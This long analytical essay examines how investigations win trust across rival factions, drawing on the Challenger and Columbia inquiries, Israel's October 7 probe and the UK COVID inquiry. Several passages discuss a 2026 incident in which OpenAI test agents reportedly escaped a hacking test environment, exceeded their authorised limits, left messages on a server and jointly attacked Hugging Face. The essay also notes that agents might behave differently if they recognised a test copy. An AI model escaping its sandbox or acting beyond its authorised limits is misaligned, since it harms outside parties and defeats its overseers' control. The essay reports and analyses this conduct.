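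The conflict-of-interest rules go further than those on removal. Members must publicly disclose their relevant jobs and financial ties, report even the appearance of a conflict, and stay out of votes from which they or their employers would "directly and materially benefit". An OpenAI employee would clearly have to stay out of a vote on a finding about OpenAI. It is less clear whether an Anthropic employee would benefit directly from a finding that embarrassed OpenAI. The board could lose most of the people who understand frontier models if it decided that competitors benefit, but OpenAI could complain that its rivals were judging it if the board decided otherwise.

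Warner's board would develop tests for dangerous capabilities and write best practices, but it would not investigate incidents. Companies and researchers could voluntarily report incidents to a separate database. Congress would have to give the board the job of investigating incidents before the board's membership rules could affect whether anyone believes an investigation.

### Neutral members or declared opponents

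Israel is having a narrower version of this argument over how to investigate the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. According to JNS's *Israel's Oct. 7 probe*, the government's and the opposition's proposals would give investigators mostly identical duties and powers, and differ mainly over who picks the members. The opposition wants the president of the Supreme Court, Yitzhak Amit, to choose them, as happens with a state commission of inquiry. The government wants the coalition and the opposition to choose them jointly in parliament.

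The case for having Amit choose the commissioners is that he stands outside party politics. The Israel Democracy Institute's *State Commissions of Inquiry* argues that handing the investigation to a body outside the political system restores public faith in that system. But the government has spent years fighting the Supreme Court over the court's powers, and its justice minister has refused to recognise Amit's appointment. Many of the government's supporters would see commissioners chosen by Amit as siding with their opponents, however fair the commissioners were.

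Neutral investigators of an AI incident would face the same difficulty. A researcher who has worked with developers looks compromised to people who want strict regulation, and one who has warned about loss of control looks like an activist to people who think such warnings are hype. An academic with no ties to either side may not know enough to read the logs.

The reader in the earlier calculation feared an investigator who would clear the officials whatever the evidence, while a developer fears one who would condemn the company whatever the evidence. A neutral panel has to overcome both suspicions. A panel of declared opponents doesn't have to seem neutral, because each reader can look for the signature of their own representative. If the developers' nominee signs a finding that the company ignored warnings, other developers can hardly attribute it to hostility.

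The drawback is that opponents may reach agreement by leaving things out, as the 9/11 commissioners did with the two presidents. A neutral panel doesn't need the factions' consent to include a damaging finding. So opponents may produce fewer findings, but more people may believe each one. To soften this trade-off, neutral experts could write the factual report, and a representative of each faction could state publicly which findings they accept and why they reject the others. The representatives could then add their credibility to a finding but couldn't remove it.

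### An experiment to settle it

We don't yet know whether declared opponents are more persuasive than neutral investigators, because none of the studies so far compared the two. An experiment could do this by giving people the same report on an invented AI incident and changing only the description of the panel. Some would read that a judge and two academics with no ties to AI had written it. Others would read that a developer's engineer, a researcher who fears losing control of AI and an opponent of regulation had all signed it.

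The participants should come from the factions, such as policy staff at AI companies, safety researchers, campaigners and legislators' aides. They would first state what they think usually causes such incidents, and the researchers would then give each person a report whose main finding either supported or contradicted that view. People should accept findings that contradict their views more often from the better panel if designers are right, and about equally often whoever signed them if sceptics are right.

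A further version should vary who chose the panel, with the government appointing its members in some reports and the factions nominating their own representatives in others. This would test whether people distrust investigators because of who appointed them, which the Nerpo experiment could not do.

Recruiting enough people would be hard. If ratings on a ten-point scale have a standard deviation of 2.5, the usual rule of thumb for detecting a one-point difference between two groups gives 16 × 2.5² = 100 people per group. Two panels and two kinds of finding make four groups, so the researchers would need 400 people from each faction. Few factions have that many people whose opinions affect policy. Showing each participant several reports on different incidents would reduce the number needed, but participants might then guess what the researchers were testing.

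The experiment should also make accepting a finding carry some risk. Participants could rate each finding privately, then say whether the researchers may publish their agreement under their organisation's name. A panel of opponents might improve the private ratings while company lawyers still refused permission to publish. Designers would then also have to address the legal risk of admitting fault.

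## Whether an investigation should assign blame: Challenger and after

Many accident investigators reduce the legal risk of admitting fault by blaming nobody. They argue that an engineer who might lose a job or go to prison for admitting a mistake will say as little as possible, so the investigators may never learn what went wrong. But to the people an accident harmed, a report that holds nobody responsible for seven deaths tends to look like a cover-up.

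A mandate doesn't have to give one answer to this, because it can treat technical cause, organisational cause and personal fault separately.

| Finding | Question | Challenger space shuttle | Hugging Face breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Technical cause** | What failed? | A rubber seal in a booster rocket | A test environment that agents could leave |
| **Organisational cause** | Why did nobody prevent it? | Managers had grown used to damaged seals | Staff saw warning signs from May, and testing continued |
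| **Personal fault** | Who acted badly enough to deserve a penalty? | Perhaps the managers who dismissed the engineers' advice | Perhaps whoever resumed the tests in July |

Investigators can often establish the technical cause from wreckage or logs without anyone confessing. The organisational cause is harder to establish, because managers have to explain what they knew and why they thought the risk acceptable, and a prosecutor would want the same answers.

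The Challenger investigation is a good test of both arguments. Its chairman declined to blame anyone and most people accepted the report, but 17 years later NASA lost another shuttle for similar reasons.

### How the overseers became investigators

Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Six days later President Ronald Reagan announced a commission under William Rogers, a former secretary of state. Its members included the astronauts Neil Armstrong and Sally Ride, the test pilot Chuck Yeager, and the Nobel-winning physicist Richard Feynman. According to the commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident*, Reagan asked it to establish the probable cause and recommend changes within 120 days, but did not ask it to determine who was at fault.

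At first the commissioners expected to oversee NASA's own investigation. But in a closed session on 10 February they learned that Morton Thiokol, the company that made the booster rockets, had initially advised against launching in the cold. Five days later Rogers announced that the decision to launch "may have been flawed". He asked NASA's acting head to keep everyone involved in that decision off the agency's investigating teams, and the commissioners took charge of the investigation themselves.

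The Challenger commissioners and their staff interviewed more than 160 people and collected over 122,000 pages of documents. They depended on NASA, which put more than 1,300 employees on the investigation, but they hired their own rocket specialists to check the tests that NASA and Thiokol ran.

### The seal

Thiokol shipped each booster in segments, and workers joined them at the launch site. At each joint a tongue fitted into a groove, and two thin rubber rings, called O-rings, sealed the gap. When the rocket ignited, the pressure bent the joint and widened the gap within about six-tenths of a second. The rings had to spring outwards fast enough to keep it sealed.

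The Rogers Commission found that a compressed rubber sealing ring recovered its shape five times as readily at 75°F as at 30°F. The air temperature at launch was 36°F, 15 degrees lower than at any previous launch. Smoke leaked from a joint in the right booster within a second of ignition, and a flame appeared there after 58 seconds. The commission blamed a faulty design that was too sensitive to temperature and several other conditions.

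Feynman made this easy to grasp at a public hearing in February. He squeezed a piece of the seal material in a clamp, dipped it in iced water, and showed that it did not spring back right away when he released it. This did not prove that cold had caused the accident. In June he still told The MacNeil/Lehrer NewsHour that cold was "one of the possibilities", though he was sure that it harmed seals used in this way. But viewers did not have to trust the commission to believe what they had seen. Someone investigating an AI incident could look for an equally simple demonstration, such as letting reporters watch an agent leave a copy of the faulty test environment.

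### The night before the launch

NASA had known for years that hot gas was damaging the booster seals. In July 1985, after a flight returned with damage to a backup seal, NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center imposed a formal constraint on further launches. Marshall's booster manager, Lawrence Mulloy, then waived the constraint for six flights in a row. The Rogers Commission found that the senior officials responsible for Challenger's launch did not know about the constraint or the waivers.

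On the evening of 27 January, Thiokol's engineers told Marshall by telephone that NASA should not launch until the seals reached 53°F, the coldest they had been on any earlier flight. George Hardy, a senior Marshall engineer, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation. Mulloy asked, "My God, Thiokol, when do you want me to launch, next April?" Thiokol's managers left the call to confer, and one of them told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Half an hour later they recommended launching. Nobody told the officials who made the final decision that Thiokol's engineers had objected.

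The investigation assigned more blame than Rogers implied when he told reporters that nobody would gain anything by "trying to assess who's to blame". The commissioners concluded that Thiokol's management had changed its position at Marshall's urging "in order to accommodate a major customer", a harsh finding about motive, though it named only a company and a NASA centre. But the report also printed the testimony with the speakers' names, including an admission by Stanley Reinartz, who ran Marshall's shuttle projects, that he had decided not to take the matter beyond Marshall. Marshall's director had announced his early retirement before the report came out, and Rogers hinted at further departures.

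The investigation also left out how long the astronauts had survived, which their families had reason to want to know. NASA's photographs showed the crew compartment falling intact from the fireball, but the commissioners did not ask about survival. Rogers said the question was outside their mandate.

Thiokol's engineers told the commission what had happened, although their testimony damaged the company. Thiokol then moved two of them, Allan McDonald and Roger Boisjoly, to lesser work, and gave McDonald a senior role again after the commissioners and members of Congress protested. Immunity from prosecution would not have helped the two men, because they had committed no crime and their punishment came from their employer.

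### One in a hundred or one in a hundred thousand

In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the report, Feynman compared estimates of the chance that a flight would destroy the shuttle and kill its crew. Working engineers put it at roughly 1 in 100, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. At the managers' rate, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

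If the chance of disaster on each flight is p, the chance of at least one disaster in n flights is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Challenger was lost on the 25th shuttle flight. The engineers' estimate implied a 22% chance of losing a shuttle by then, while the managers' implied a chance of about 1 in 4,000. NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights in total, or about 1 in 68, so the engineers' estimate was much closer.

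The engineers did not all agree, however. For the main engines alone, engineers at the manufacturer estimated the chance of failure at 1 in 10,000, while Marshall's engineers estimated it at 1 in 300. Dividing the staff into realistic engineers and deluded managers would misjudge some people in both groups.

Feynman also showed how intelligent people had misled themselves. On an earlier flight, hot gas had eaten into an O-ring to a third of its radius. A test had suggested the ring would fail only if the damage went three times as deep, so officials claimed "a safety factor of three". Feynman compared this to a new bridge whose beam cracks a third of the way through under a normal load. The bridge has no safety factor, because the beam should not have cracked at all.

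Despite his severe tone, Feynman didn't accuse anyone. He thought managers might have exaggerated the shuttle's safety to secure funding, or might have sincerely believed their figures. When The MacNeil/Lehrer NewsHour asked why the commission had blamed nobody, he said he did not know how to assign blame or "whether it does any good".

The Christian Science Monitor's *Shuttle panel lays NASA's faults bare* reported that Rogers had insisted on softening Feynman's appendix. Feynman objected to a tenth recommendation, and the commissioners reduced it to a closing thought urging support for NASA. The 9/11 commissioners gave up minority opinions to protect their unanimity. Rogers let Feynman publish his own figures, and all the commissioners still supported the report. His approach may be the better model for a technical dispute.

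### Who accepted the account

NASA's new administrator, James Fletcher, said the fault was NASA's, not any single person's or group's. He added, "I don't think we should be assigning blame." Admitting NASA's fault was a real concession, but treating it as shared also suited Fletcher, who had run NASA in the 1970s when it chose Thiokol to build the boosters.

Congress is a better example of acceptance. After ten hearings, the House Committee on Science and Technology agreed in *Investigation of the Challenger Accident* (1986) that the joint had failed because of a faulty design. It also admitted, as legislators rarely do, that Congress had contributed to the disaster by helping to create the pressure for 24 launches a year, which had made NASA less safe.

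But the committee disputed the commissioners' account of the organisational cause, which stressed that warnings did not reach the top. The committee said that information about the seals had reached every level of shuttle management, and that the underlying problem was years of poor technical decisions by senior people at NASA and Thiokol. The difference matters because better reporting will not help managers who already have the facts and misjudge them.

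Marshall's managers had the most to lose, and they did not accept the commission's account of their conduct. When reporters asked Hardy about the commission's fairness during the hearings, he said, "I may have something to say about that when they finish", according to The MacNeil/Lehrer NewsHour. Dunar and Waring set out the managers' case in *The Challenger Accident* (1999), a chapter of NASA's history of the centre. They argue that the commissioners "oversimplified complex events" by dismissing what Marshall's staff told them. The managers had studied the joint for years and thought it safe, so they saw no danger to report.

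NASA published this history, so it is likely to show some sympathy for NASA's staff. But Dunar and Waring also report evidence against the managers that the commissioners had overlooked. In December 1985 NASA had invited other companies to compete for Thiokol's work, which gave Thiokol a strong reason to please NASA.

Dunar and Waring also criticise the engineering. Nobody on the call had plotted seal damage against temperature for all the earlier flights. Three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above had damage in the relevant joints, as did all four flights below 63°F. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the seven damaged flights would include all four cold ones would have been about 1 in 300. This figure overstates the case a little, because Dunar and Waring knew the results when they divided the flights into cold and warm. But a chart would still have been far more persuasive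 than Boisjoly's statement that the cold was "away from goodness".

Outside experts praised the report but noticed a gap. John Pike of the Federation of American Scientists told The Christian Science Monitor that the commissioners had indicted the way NASA ran the whole programme but had included no chapter on the question, "Well, why was this happening?"

### Vaughan's answer: the managers followed the rules

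The sociologist Diane Vaughan gave the best-known answer in *The Challenger Launch Decision*, published on the tenth anniversary of the disaster and discussed in Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*. She concluded that managers had mostly followed the rules, and that the organisation's rules and habits had led them to launch. She had expected to find that they broke safety rules to meet a schedule.

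Engineers gradually came to accept damage that the design did not allow for. They studied it and explained why the shuttle could still fly. Their explanation passed formal review, and everyone then expected such damage. When slightly worse damage appeared, the engineers compared it with the last accepted case rather than with the original design. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. The waivers that looked damning to the public were part of an approved procedure for flying with a known risk.

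Even the argument on the night before the launch followed a sensible rule that engineers should support recommendations with numbers, which normally kept guesswork out of launch decisions. Boisjoly's warning about cold seals was correct, but he had too little data to quantify the danger, so the rule contributed to the warning's rejection.

If Vaughan is right, firing Mulloy would have changed little, since his successor would have inherited the same procedures and the same list of accepted problems. Mulloy's testimony to the commission gives some support for this. He said he no longer considered seal damage an anomaly to resolve before the next flight, because NASA had accepted the risk and expected the damage.

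The main objection to Vaughan's account is that not everyone followed the rules. The House committee thought Reinartz might have violated NASA's policy by not telling the associate administrator about the telephone call. Marshall's representative at the launch site said that they had always passed on such matters in the past. Reinartz replied that the question had been settled and the launch broke none of the formal criteria. An explanation based on routine can also excuse too much, because people sometimes justify their actions by a procedure they suspect is wrong. Vaughan's account is still more useful than the commission's for preventing the next accident, since it explains why conscientious people would make the same decision again.

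### Columbia

On 1 February 2003, the shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth, and seven more astronauts died. During the launch, a piece of insulating foam had fallen from the external tank and broken the edge of a wing. Foam had hit shuttles on many earlier flights, and managers had come to see it mainly as a repair job between missions. Engineers wanted photographs of the wing in orbit but could not persuade managers that the request was necessary.

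In its August 2003 report, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board judged that NASA had not fixed the institutional failures that led to Challenger. The Rogers Commission had called for an independent safety office, and NASA set one up at its headquarters. But safety staff elsewhere still got their funding from the programmes they were supposed to check. The commission had also complained in 1986 that NASA seemed to require a contractor to prove that a launch was unsafe, rather than that it was safe. The board found that managers had made much the same demand of engineers who worried about the foam that struck Columbia.

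The board also answered Pike's question. It traced the accident back through NASA's budgets and schedules to decisions by Congress and the White House.

Vaughan helped the board write its comparison of the two accidents, so the board's agreement with her is not independent confirmation. But the board studied NASA's conduct in 2003 for itself and found the old pattern among mostly different managers. This is good evidence against the idea that a few bad managers were the problem.

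NASA accepted the technical finding of 1986 and redesigned the booster joint, and no booster joint failed in the 110 flights that followed. It also accepted the organisational finding, but responded mainly by moving people and offices around, and managers went on treating unexplained damage as normal. A report can therefore be widely accepted and still leave a cause in place, particularly if the cause is a habit of judgement that no single repair can remove.

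It is hard to show that blaming individuals would have worked better, since punishing Marshall's managers might have taught their successors either to be careful or to write less down. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board took many statements in confidence, whereas the Rogers Commission had printed its testimony under the witnesses' names. Some members of Congress objected to the board's secrecy. The board gave the fuller account of the organisation, but two accidents are too few to show that confidentiality was the reason.

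### The official investigations of 2026

AI developers who disclosed incidents in 2026 soon faced officials who wanted to know whom to punish. House Democrats (2026) sent OpenAI 23 questions on 10 August. They mostly asked for facts, such as when the agents reached the internet, and they sensibly included a question about what OpenAI still did not know. But in the same letter they referred to "potential negligence" and said that Congress must investigate OpenAI's "culpability". Given that language, a lawyer would hesitate to let OpenAI discuss its uncertainties in reply.

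The letter also asked how often in the past year an agent had acted outside its authorised limits, which puts companies that keep a careful count at a disadvantage. A similar letter asked Anthropic what protocols it had introduced since its own agents' breaches, according to The Next Web's *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic*.

Neither letter could compel an answer, but state officials have more power. Fifteen states told OpenAI to preserve evidence, and 42 attorneys general opened a wider investigation (The Next Web, *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*). Alabama's attorney general, who has subpoenaed the company, called the attack an "AI lab leak" (The Irish Times, *Report finds 700 ‘rogue’ OpenAI agents worked together on hack*, 2026). The phrase compares the agents to an escaped virus and implies OpenAI was careless.

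Senator Josh Hawley gave OpenAI until 1 October to answer 16 questions and hand over records. He said its decision to keep testing after it had detected problems was reckless. The Next Web pointed out that the evidence for this charge came from OpenAI's own report of 26 August. Lawyers at other developers will have noticed that a company's own report can be used against it.

Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as early as that month. Under the AI Act, the Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, although some lawyers argue that the Act exempts research of this kind.

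It is hard to tell whether the threat of punishment discourages disclosure. OpenAI published its most damaging admissions after the House letter and the first demands from the states, so the threat did not silence it and may have prompted the admissions. But OpenAI did not name the people who decided to resume testing, and it has not released the full logs, though it would probably have withheld some of this even without the threat. Outsiders would not know about companies that stayed silent because they feared punishment, and those cases matter most for judging the threat's effect.

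OpenAI has also asked Congress to require developers to give written notice when a model bypasses security controls. This requirement would give companies less reason to hide such incidents, since doing so would break the law, but it would not make anyone more willing to explain them afterwards.

### Separating learning from punishment

Immunity should cover people but not companies. American companies have no constitutional right to withhold evidence on the ground that it incriminates them, so a body with subpoena power could demand OpenAI's logs and internal messages without promising anything in return. Individual employees do have that right, and investigators need their help to understand why a warning seemed unimportant at the time.

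Legal protection for witnesses should also be narrow. US federal law lets Congress compel a witness to testify in return for a promise that prosecutors will not use the testimony, or anything they learn from it, against that witness in a criminal case. The Grenfell undertaking protected only the witness's own words. The broader American promise can defeat a prosecution, as it did after Congress gave immunity to Oliver North, a White House aide in the Iran-Contra affair of the 1980s. An appeals court set aside his convictions because his televised testimony might have influenced witnesses at his trial. An AI investigator could reduce this risk by first giving prosecutors time to record the evidence they already have, then hearing such witnesses in private. Anyone who lied or destroyed logs should lose the protection.

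This still leaves the company exposed. An engineer with immunity could describe an ignored warning, and California could try to use that description in its civil suit against OpenAI. An American promise would not bind the European Commission either. Congress could bar civil plaintiffs and regulators from using interviews given to the investigators but still let them use the company's records. The victims would keep most of their evidence, and employees would have less reason to fear that an honest answer would make their employer lose a lawsuit.

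Aviation encourages people to report mistakes before anyone is hurt. Pilots and others can send confidential reports to a system that NASA runs for the FAA. If they report an unintentional violation within ten days, the FAA will generally not penalize them for it. This protection does not cover accidents or crimes. A similar rule for AI could protect an engineer who reported agents leaving messages on a server in May, but not a manager who concealed a break-in in July.

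The investigators should still say who made the important decisions and what they knew. The Rogers Commission did this when it got Reinartz to confirm that he had decided not to take the engineers' concerns beyond Marshall. A report on an AI incident could identify who approved the restart in July and which alarms they had seen, and leave a court to decide whether the decision was negligent. Victims would be more likely to believe such a report than one that attributes every mistake to "the organisation".

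Vaughan's work suggests that the mandate should also cover the warnings that staff considered and dismissed over the previous year, as well as the one just before the disaster. If OpenAI's engineers had often seen agents cheat or exceed their limits without serious harm, the message board in May may have looked routine. Punishing whoever dismissed it would not stop the next team from dismissing a similar warning.

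## Whether findings about what might have been can be shared: the COVID inquiries

Vaughan's argument that other managers would also have launched Challenger is about something that never happened. Investigators can't avoid conclusions about what would have happened if someone had acted differently, because a missed warning matters only if acting on it would have changed the outcome. Rival groups disagree about these counterfactual findings far more than about chronologies.

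Nobody disputes that the British government ordered people to stay at home on 23 March 2020. Estimating how many lives an order on 16 March would have saved requires a model of how the virus spread, and readers can question each of the model's assumptions. To conclude that the order *should* have come on 16 March, an investigator must also weigh those lives against lost schooling, income and liberty, and people who trust the same model can still disagree about how to weigh them.

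### Ten reports and a fight over WhatsApp

Boris Johnson, the prime minister during most of the pandemic, set the terms of reference for the inquiry into his own government's conduct. The chair, Heather Hallett, a retired appeal court judge, divided the work into ten modules, each with its own hearings. She published her first report in July 2024 and had published seven by December 2026, with the rest due in 2027. The inquiry has cost £200 million, according to *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved* (Johnston, 2026).

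British ministers had run much of their pandemic response over WhatsApp. In April 2023 Hallett used her legal powers to demand Johnson's messages, diaries and notebooks, and the messages of one of his advisers, with nothing blacked out. The Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister, refused to hand over passages it considered "unambiguously irrelevant" and took her to court. It had a fair point, since ministers' messages contain plenty about their families and unrelated policies. But in July 2023 the High Court ruled that the chair decides what is relevant, and that she should return anything plainly irrelevant.

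Even with the ruling, Hallett couldn't obtain messages that no longer existed. About 5,000 were missing from Johnson's old phone from late January to early June 2020, which includes the weeks before the first lockdown. He denied deleting them. Rishi Sunak, then chancellor, said he had lost his when he changed phones, and Scotland's first minister, Nicola Sturgeon, had deleted hers. Hallett had to reconstruct ministers' reasoning partly from what other people had written down. Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, had kept private evening notes, and in one from May 2020 he described Johnson as "clearly bamboozled".

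### Where the 23,000 came from

In her second report, *Module 2 report core decision making and political governance*, published in November 2025, Hallett summed up the response of the UK's four governments as "too little, too late". News coverage concentrated on the finding that England would have had about 23,000 fewer deaths in the first wave, a fall of 48%, if lockdown had begun a week earlier.

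Knock, Whittles and colleagues built the model behind this number at Imperial College London and described it in *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic* (2021). For each region of England, they divided people by age and stage of infection (not yet infected, infected but not yet infectious, infectious, or recovered). They also included care homes and hospitals. They adjusted the model until it reproduced the recorded deaths, hospital admissions, test results and antibody surveys, then ran it again with the lockdown starting a week earlier. In the model, deaths up to 1 July 2020 fell from 48,600 to 25,600 (95% range 15,900 to 38,400).

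The inquiry subtracted one figure from the other to get 23,000. That is 47% of 48,600, so the published 48% probably comes from rounding or a slightly different baseline. If 48,600 is right, the model's range for lives saved is about 10,200 to 32,700.

A simplified formula shows why a week could matter so much, and why models disagree. If infections double every T days until the measures begin, and the epidemic then follows the same course a week sooner, then

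deaths with earlier measures = actual deaths × 2^(−7/T)

The formula implies that locking down a week earlier would have halved the deaths if infections were doubling every seven days, or cut them by three-quarters if they were doubling every three and a half. A separate model in *Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths* gave 74% fewer cases and about 34,000 fewer deaths by 1 June. It also suggested that England could have spent 35 days in full lockdown instead of 69. Such models are more complicated than the formula, but their results depend just as heavily on the assumed speed of spread in early March, when hardly anyone was being tested.

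### What has to be true for the number to be right

The figure of 23,000 deaths measures the combined effect of taking two decisions earlier. In the modelled scenario, ministers advised people to avoid contact on 9 March, instead of 16 March, and ordered them to stay at home on 16 March. *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report*, by Britain's Office for Statistics Regulation, explains that Neil Ferguson, a co-author of the paper who had given evidence to the inquiry, confirmed to the regulator that the model moved both measures. Most readers would assume that the 23,000 people died only because ministers issued advice on 16 March when they should have issued an order. The figure also includes the effect of the earlier advice, and nobody can tell from it how much either decision would have achieved alone.

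Hallett also found that if the voluntary measures had come sooner, the lockdown might have been shorter, and "conceivably, it might not have been necessary at all". She did not quantify this. Somebody who opposes lockdowns could reasonably argue that earlier advice would have prevented some of the 23,000 deaths.

The modellers also had to assume that people would have behaved the same way a week earlier. By 23 March the British public had watched hospitals in northern Italy fill up, and many had already stopped travelling. They had less reason to be afraid on 9 March. Ferguson told the inquiry that very few models try to predict such changes in behaviour, because scientists don't understand them well enough.

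The count of 23,000 also stops on 1 July, and some of those people might have died the following winter instead. Knock and colleagues warned that an earlier lockdown would have left fewer people with immunity, which could have led to a larger second wave unless the government had also brought forward its autumn restrictions. They estimated that each infected person infected 0.88 others on average during the November lockdown, and would have infected 1.05 without the immunity left by the first wave, enough for the epidemic to keep growing. Hallett found that ministers acted too late in the autumn as well, so it's hard to be confident that they would have moved faster if the spring had gone better.

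The estimate is still useful. Even the bottom of the range is about 10,000 lives, and a second model gave a higher figure. But the range covers only the uncertainty inside the model, not the possibility that the public might have reacted differently or the government might have mishandled the autumn.

### How "could have" became "would have"

Knock and colleagues wrote that an earlier lockdown "could have" reduced deaths. The inquiry kept that wording in its main report, which is over 800 pages long, but wrote in the executive summary that modelling "has established" that deaths "would have been reduced". The BBC's *UK did 'too little, too late', leading to thousands more Covid deaths* went further, stating that the delay "led to 23,000 more deaths".

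On 19 February 2026 the statistics regulator told the inquiry that its summary risked misleading the public, though the regulator did not question the conclusions. The inquiry's secretary replied the same day, in *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*, that "established" had been "too definitive". He promised stronger checks on later summaries and said the letter would appear beside the report. But he defended the finding, saying it rested on all the evidence and not on one model. He also correctly pointed out that the published paper had not made clear that the voluntary measures moved too.

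The mistake is embarrassing because the same report warns against it. Hallett (2025), in *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C*, criticised ministers for confusing forecasts of what will happen with scenarios of what would happen under stated conditions. She also recommended that scientific advisers state how confident they are and explain the sources of their uncertainty. Her summary would have met that standard if it had included a range and two sentences on assumptions.

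### What critics and defenders said

Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson, two Oxford academics, seized on the inconsistency. In the analysis that Johnston reports, they argued that nobody can test the model's assumptions and that it mixes the effects of law and voluntary behaviour. Both criticisms are right, though the first applies to any estimate of what might have been. They also said, wrongly, that the modelling had not appeared in a peer-reviewed journal. *Science Translational Medicine* published it in July 2021.

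In *Some statistical aspects of the Covid-19 response*, Wood, Wit and colleagues (2024) criticise lockdown modelling in general more fundamentally. Governments impose lockdowns after other measures, while deaths are still rising, and deaths lag infections by weeks. Deaths would therefore rise before a lockdown and fall after it whether or not the lockdown caused the fall. They worked backwards from daily deaths to estimate when people had caught the virus, and found that infections in England were already declining before the first lockdown. Two large surveys of random samples of the population also suggested that infections were declining before the lockdowns they covered.

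If they are right, voluntary changes deserve much of the credit that people give to the law. But this argument is about which measure worked. Acting a week earlier could still have saved lives, since earlier voluntary changes would also have stopped infections sooner.

Wood and colleagues also tried to weigh the harms. They assumed that Britain's measures saved at most 300,000 lives, with ten years of life each, and cost £1 trillion in borrowing and lost economic activity. That is roughly £330,000 per year of life, against the £30,000 that the health service normally considers worth paying for a medicine. Their calculation has its own counterfactual problem, because they attribute the whole £1 trillion to the measures. An uncontrolled epidemic would also have greatly reduced economic activity, as frightened people stayed at home, and nobody could observe how large that loss would have been.

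Hallett made no comparable calculation. She rejected the criticism that the governments were wrong to impose a lockdown on 23 March, and left most of the social and economic damage to later modules. Dividing the inquiry into modules made it manageable, but it meant she judged the timing of the lockdown more than a year before she was due to finish reporting on that damage. UnHerd (2025), a British opinion site, called the lack of a cost-benefit analysis "inexcusable". Sixteen months earlier, an article in UnHerd (2024) had praised her first report for delivering "a devastating blow to the lockdown consensus". The chair and her methods had not changed between the two reports. Like the readers in Sulitzeanu-Kenan's experiment, the site judged the inquiry by its conclusions.

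Other critics of lockdown picked out the findings that suited them. GB News' *'Draconian' lockdowns could have been avoided entirely, damning Covid inquiry report finds* led with the conclusion about voluntary measures. One scientific witness, writing in allAfrica's *Inquiry Says Covid Lockdowns Could Have Been Avoided*, thought Hallett was justified in reporting that lockdown came a week late, since most witnesses who addressed the question had said so. But the same witness had heard surprisingly little about how the country might have managed without a lockdown. When most witnesses argue about timing, the chair will naturally reach a finding about that.

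The bereaved mostly welcomed the report. Brenda Doherty, whose mother was the first woman in Northern Ireland to die of COVID, told the BBC that it had "hit the nail on the head" and that an earlier lockdown would have saved people like her mother. The estimate covered only England, however, and no model can show which individuals would have lived. The Independent's *Covid inquiry latest* (2025) reported that the campaign group Covid-19 Bereaved Families for Justice UK wanted Johnson removed from public life, and that he had yet to respond the day after the report was published. The British Medical Association, a core participant, also endorsed the findings in *23,000 COVID deaths could have been avoided with earlier lockdown, inquiry finds*.

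These groups conceded little by agreeing. Matt Hancock, who was health secretary in March 2020, conceded more when he told the inquiry that lockdown should have come three weeks earlier. A sceptic would reply that he was criticising a decision that was mainly the prime minister's.

### Findings that needed no model

Hallett's later reports contain more findings that readers can check against records. The fifth, in July 2026, covered procurement. The Irish Times' *UK wasted €11bn on defective or unused PPE during pandemic* (2026) reports that she found Britain had wasted €11bn on protective equipment, and that she criticised the fast-tracking of offers from ministers' contacts. The sixth, in October, covered care homes. *What we learned from Covid Inquiry report on social care* (Marsden, 2026) reports that Hallett found no basis for Hancock's claim to have thrown a "protective ring" around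 them. The seventh, on testing and contact tracing, followed on 19 November.

The World Socialist Web Site's *Social Darwinism in social care exposed by sixth UK COVID-19 Inquiry report* (2026) criticised even these findings, accusing the inquiry of exonerating the ruling class because it held nobody accountable for the deaths in care homes. The complaint was about responsibility, and the site still used the report's account of what went wrong as evidence for its own case. Most lockdown critics did not do the same with the 23,000 figure.

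### Labelling what comes from a model

An investigator could have presented the lockdown findings so that a reader who rejected one could keep the others.

| Kind of finding | Lockdown example | What to publish beside it |
|---|---|---|
| **Record** | The government issued advice on 16 March 2020 and ordered a lockdown on 23 March | The documents |
| **Estimate** | If both steps had come a week earlier, England might have had about 23,000 fewer deaths by 1 July | The range, the exact scenario, the main assumptions and the results of other models |
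| **Judgement** | The lockdown should have begun a week earlier | The harms on each side and how the investigator weighed them |

The label has to appear with the number in the summary and the press release, because few people read 800 pages. It would also help to get estimates from two teams, at least one of which had no part in the original decisions. Ferguson's group had produced some of the projections that led to the lockdown, and he then helped estimate the harm done by the delay. That gave critics an easy reason to ignore the estimate, though it doesn't make the estimate wrong.

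A report on the Hugging Face breach would need the same labels. The records alone would show that if OpenAI had not restarted its hacking tests on 7 July, the agents in those tests could not have attacked anyone on 11 July. Investigators could only estimate whether the attack would have happened without the impossible tasks in ExploitGym. Unlike epidemiologists, who can't rerun March 2020, they could put the same models in a sealed copy of the test, remove the impossible tasks and run it repeatedly. If none of 100 independent runs produced an attack, the chance of an attack in any one run would very likely be below 3%. This would still be an estimate, because the agents might behave differently if they recognised the copy, but rival groups could repeat the experiment and change the assumptions they disliked. Deciding whether OpenAI *should* have stopped testing in June requires a judgement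 about how much risk the research was worth.

### The United States: two parties, two reports

The United States never held a national inquiry. In 2022 two senators, the Democrat Patty Murray and the Republican Richard Burr, proposed a panel modelled on the 9/11 Commission, but Congress left it out of the law it passed that December. Philip Zelikow, who had directed the 9/11 Commission, had meanwhile gathered a group of experts to prepare for such an inquiry. The group had no subpoena power or official standing, and it published its findings as a book in 2023.

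That left the House of Representatives, whose select subcommittee on the pandemic investigated political interference by Donald Trump's administration while Democrats controlled it. Republicans took over in 2023 and shifted its focus to the origin of the virus and the conduct of public health officials. In December 2024 the Republican majority published a final report of more than 500 pages, and the Democrats issued their own.

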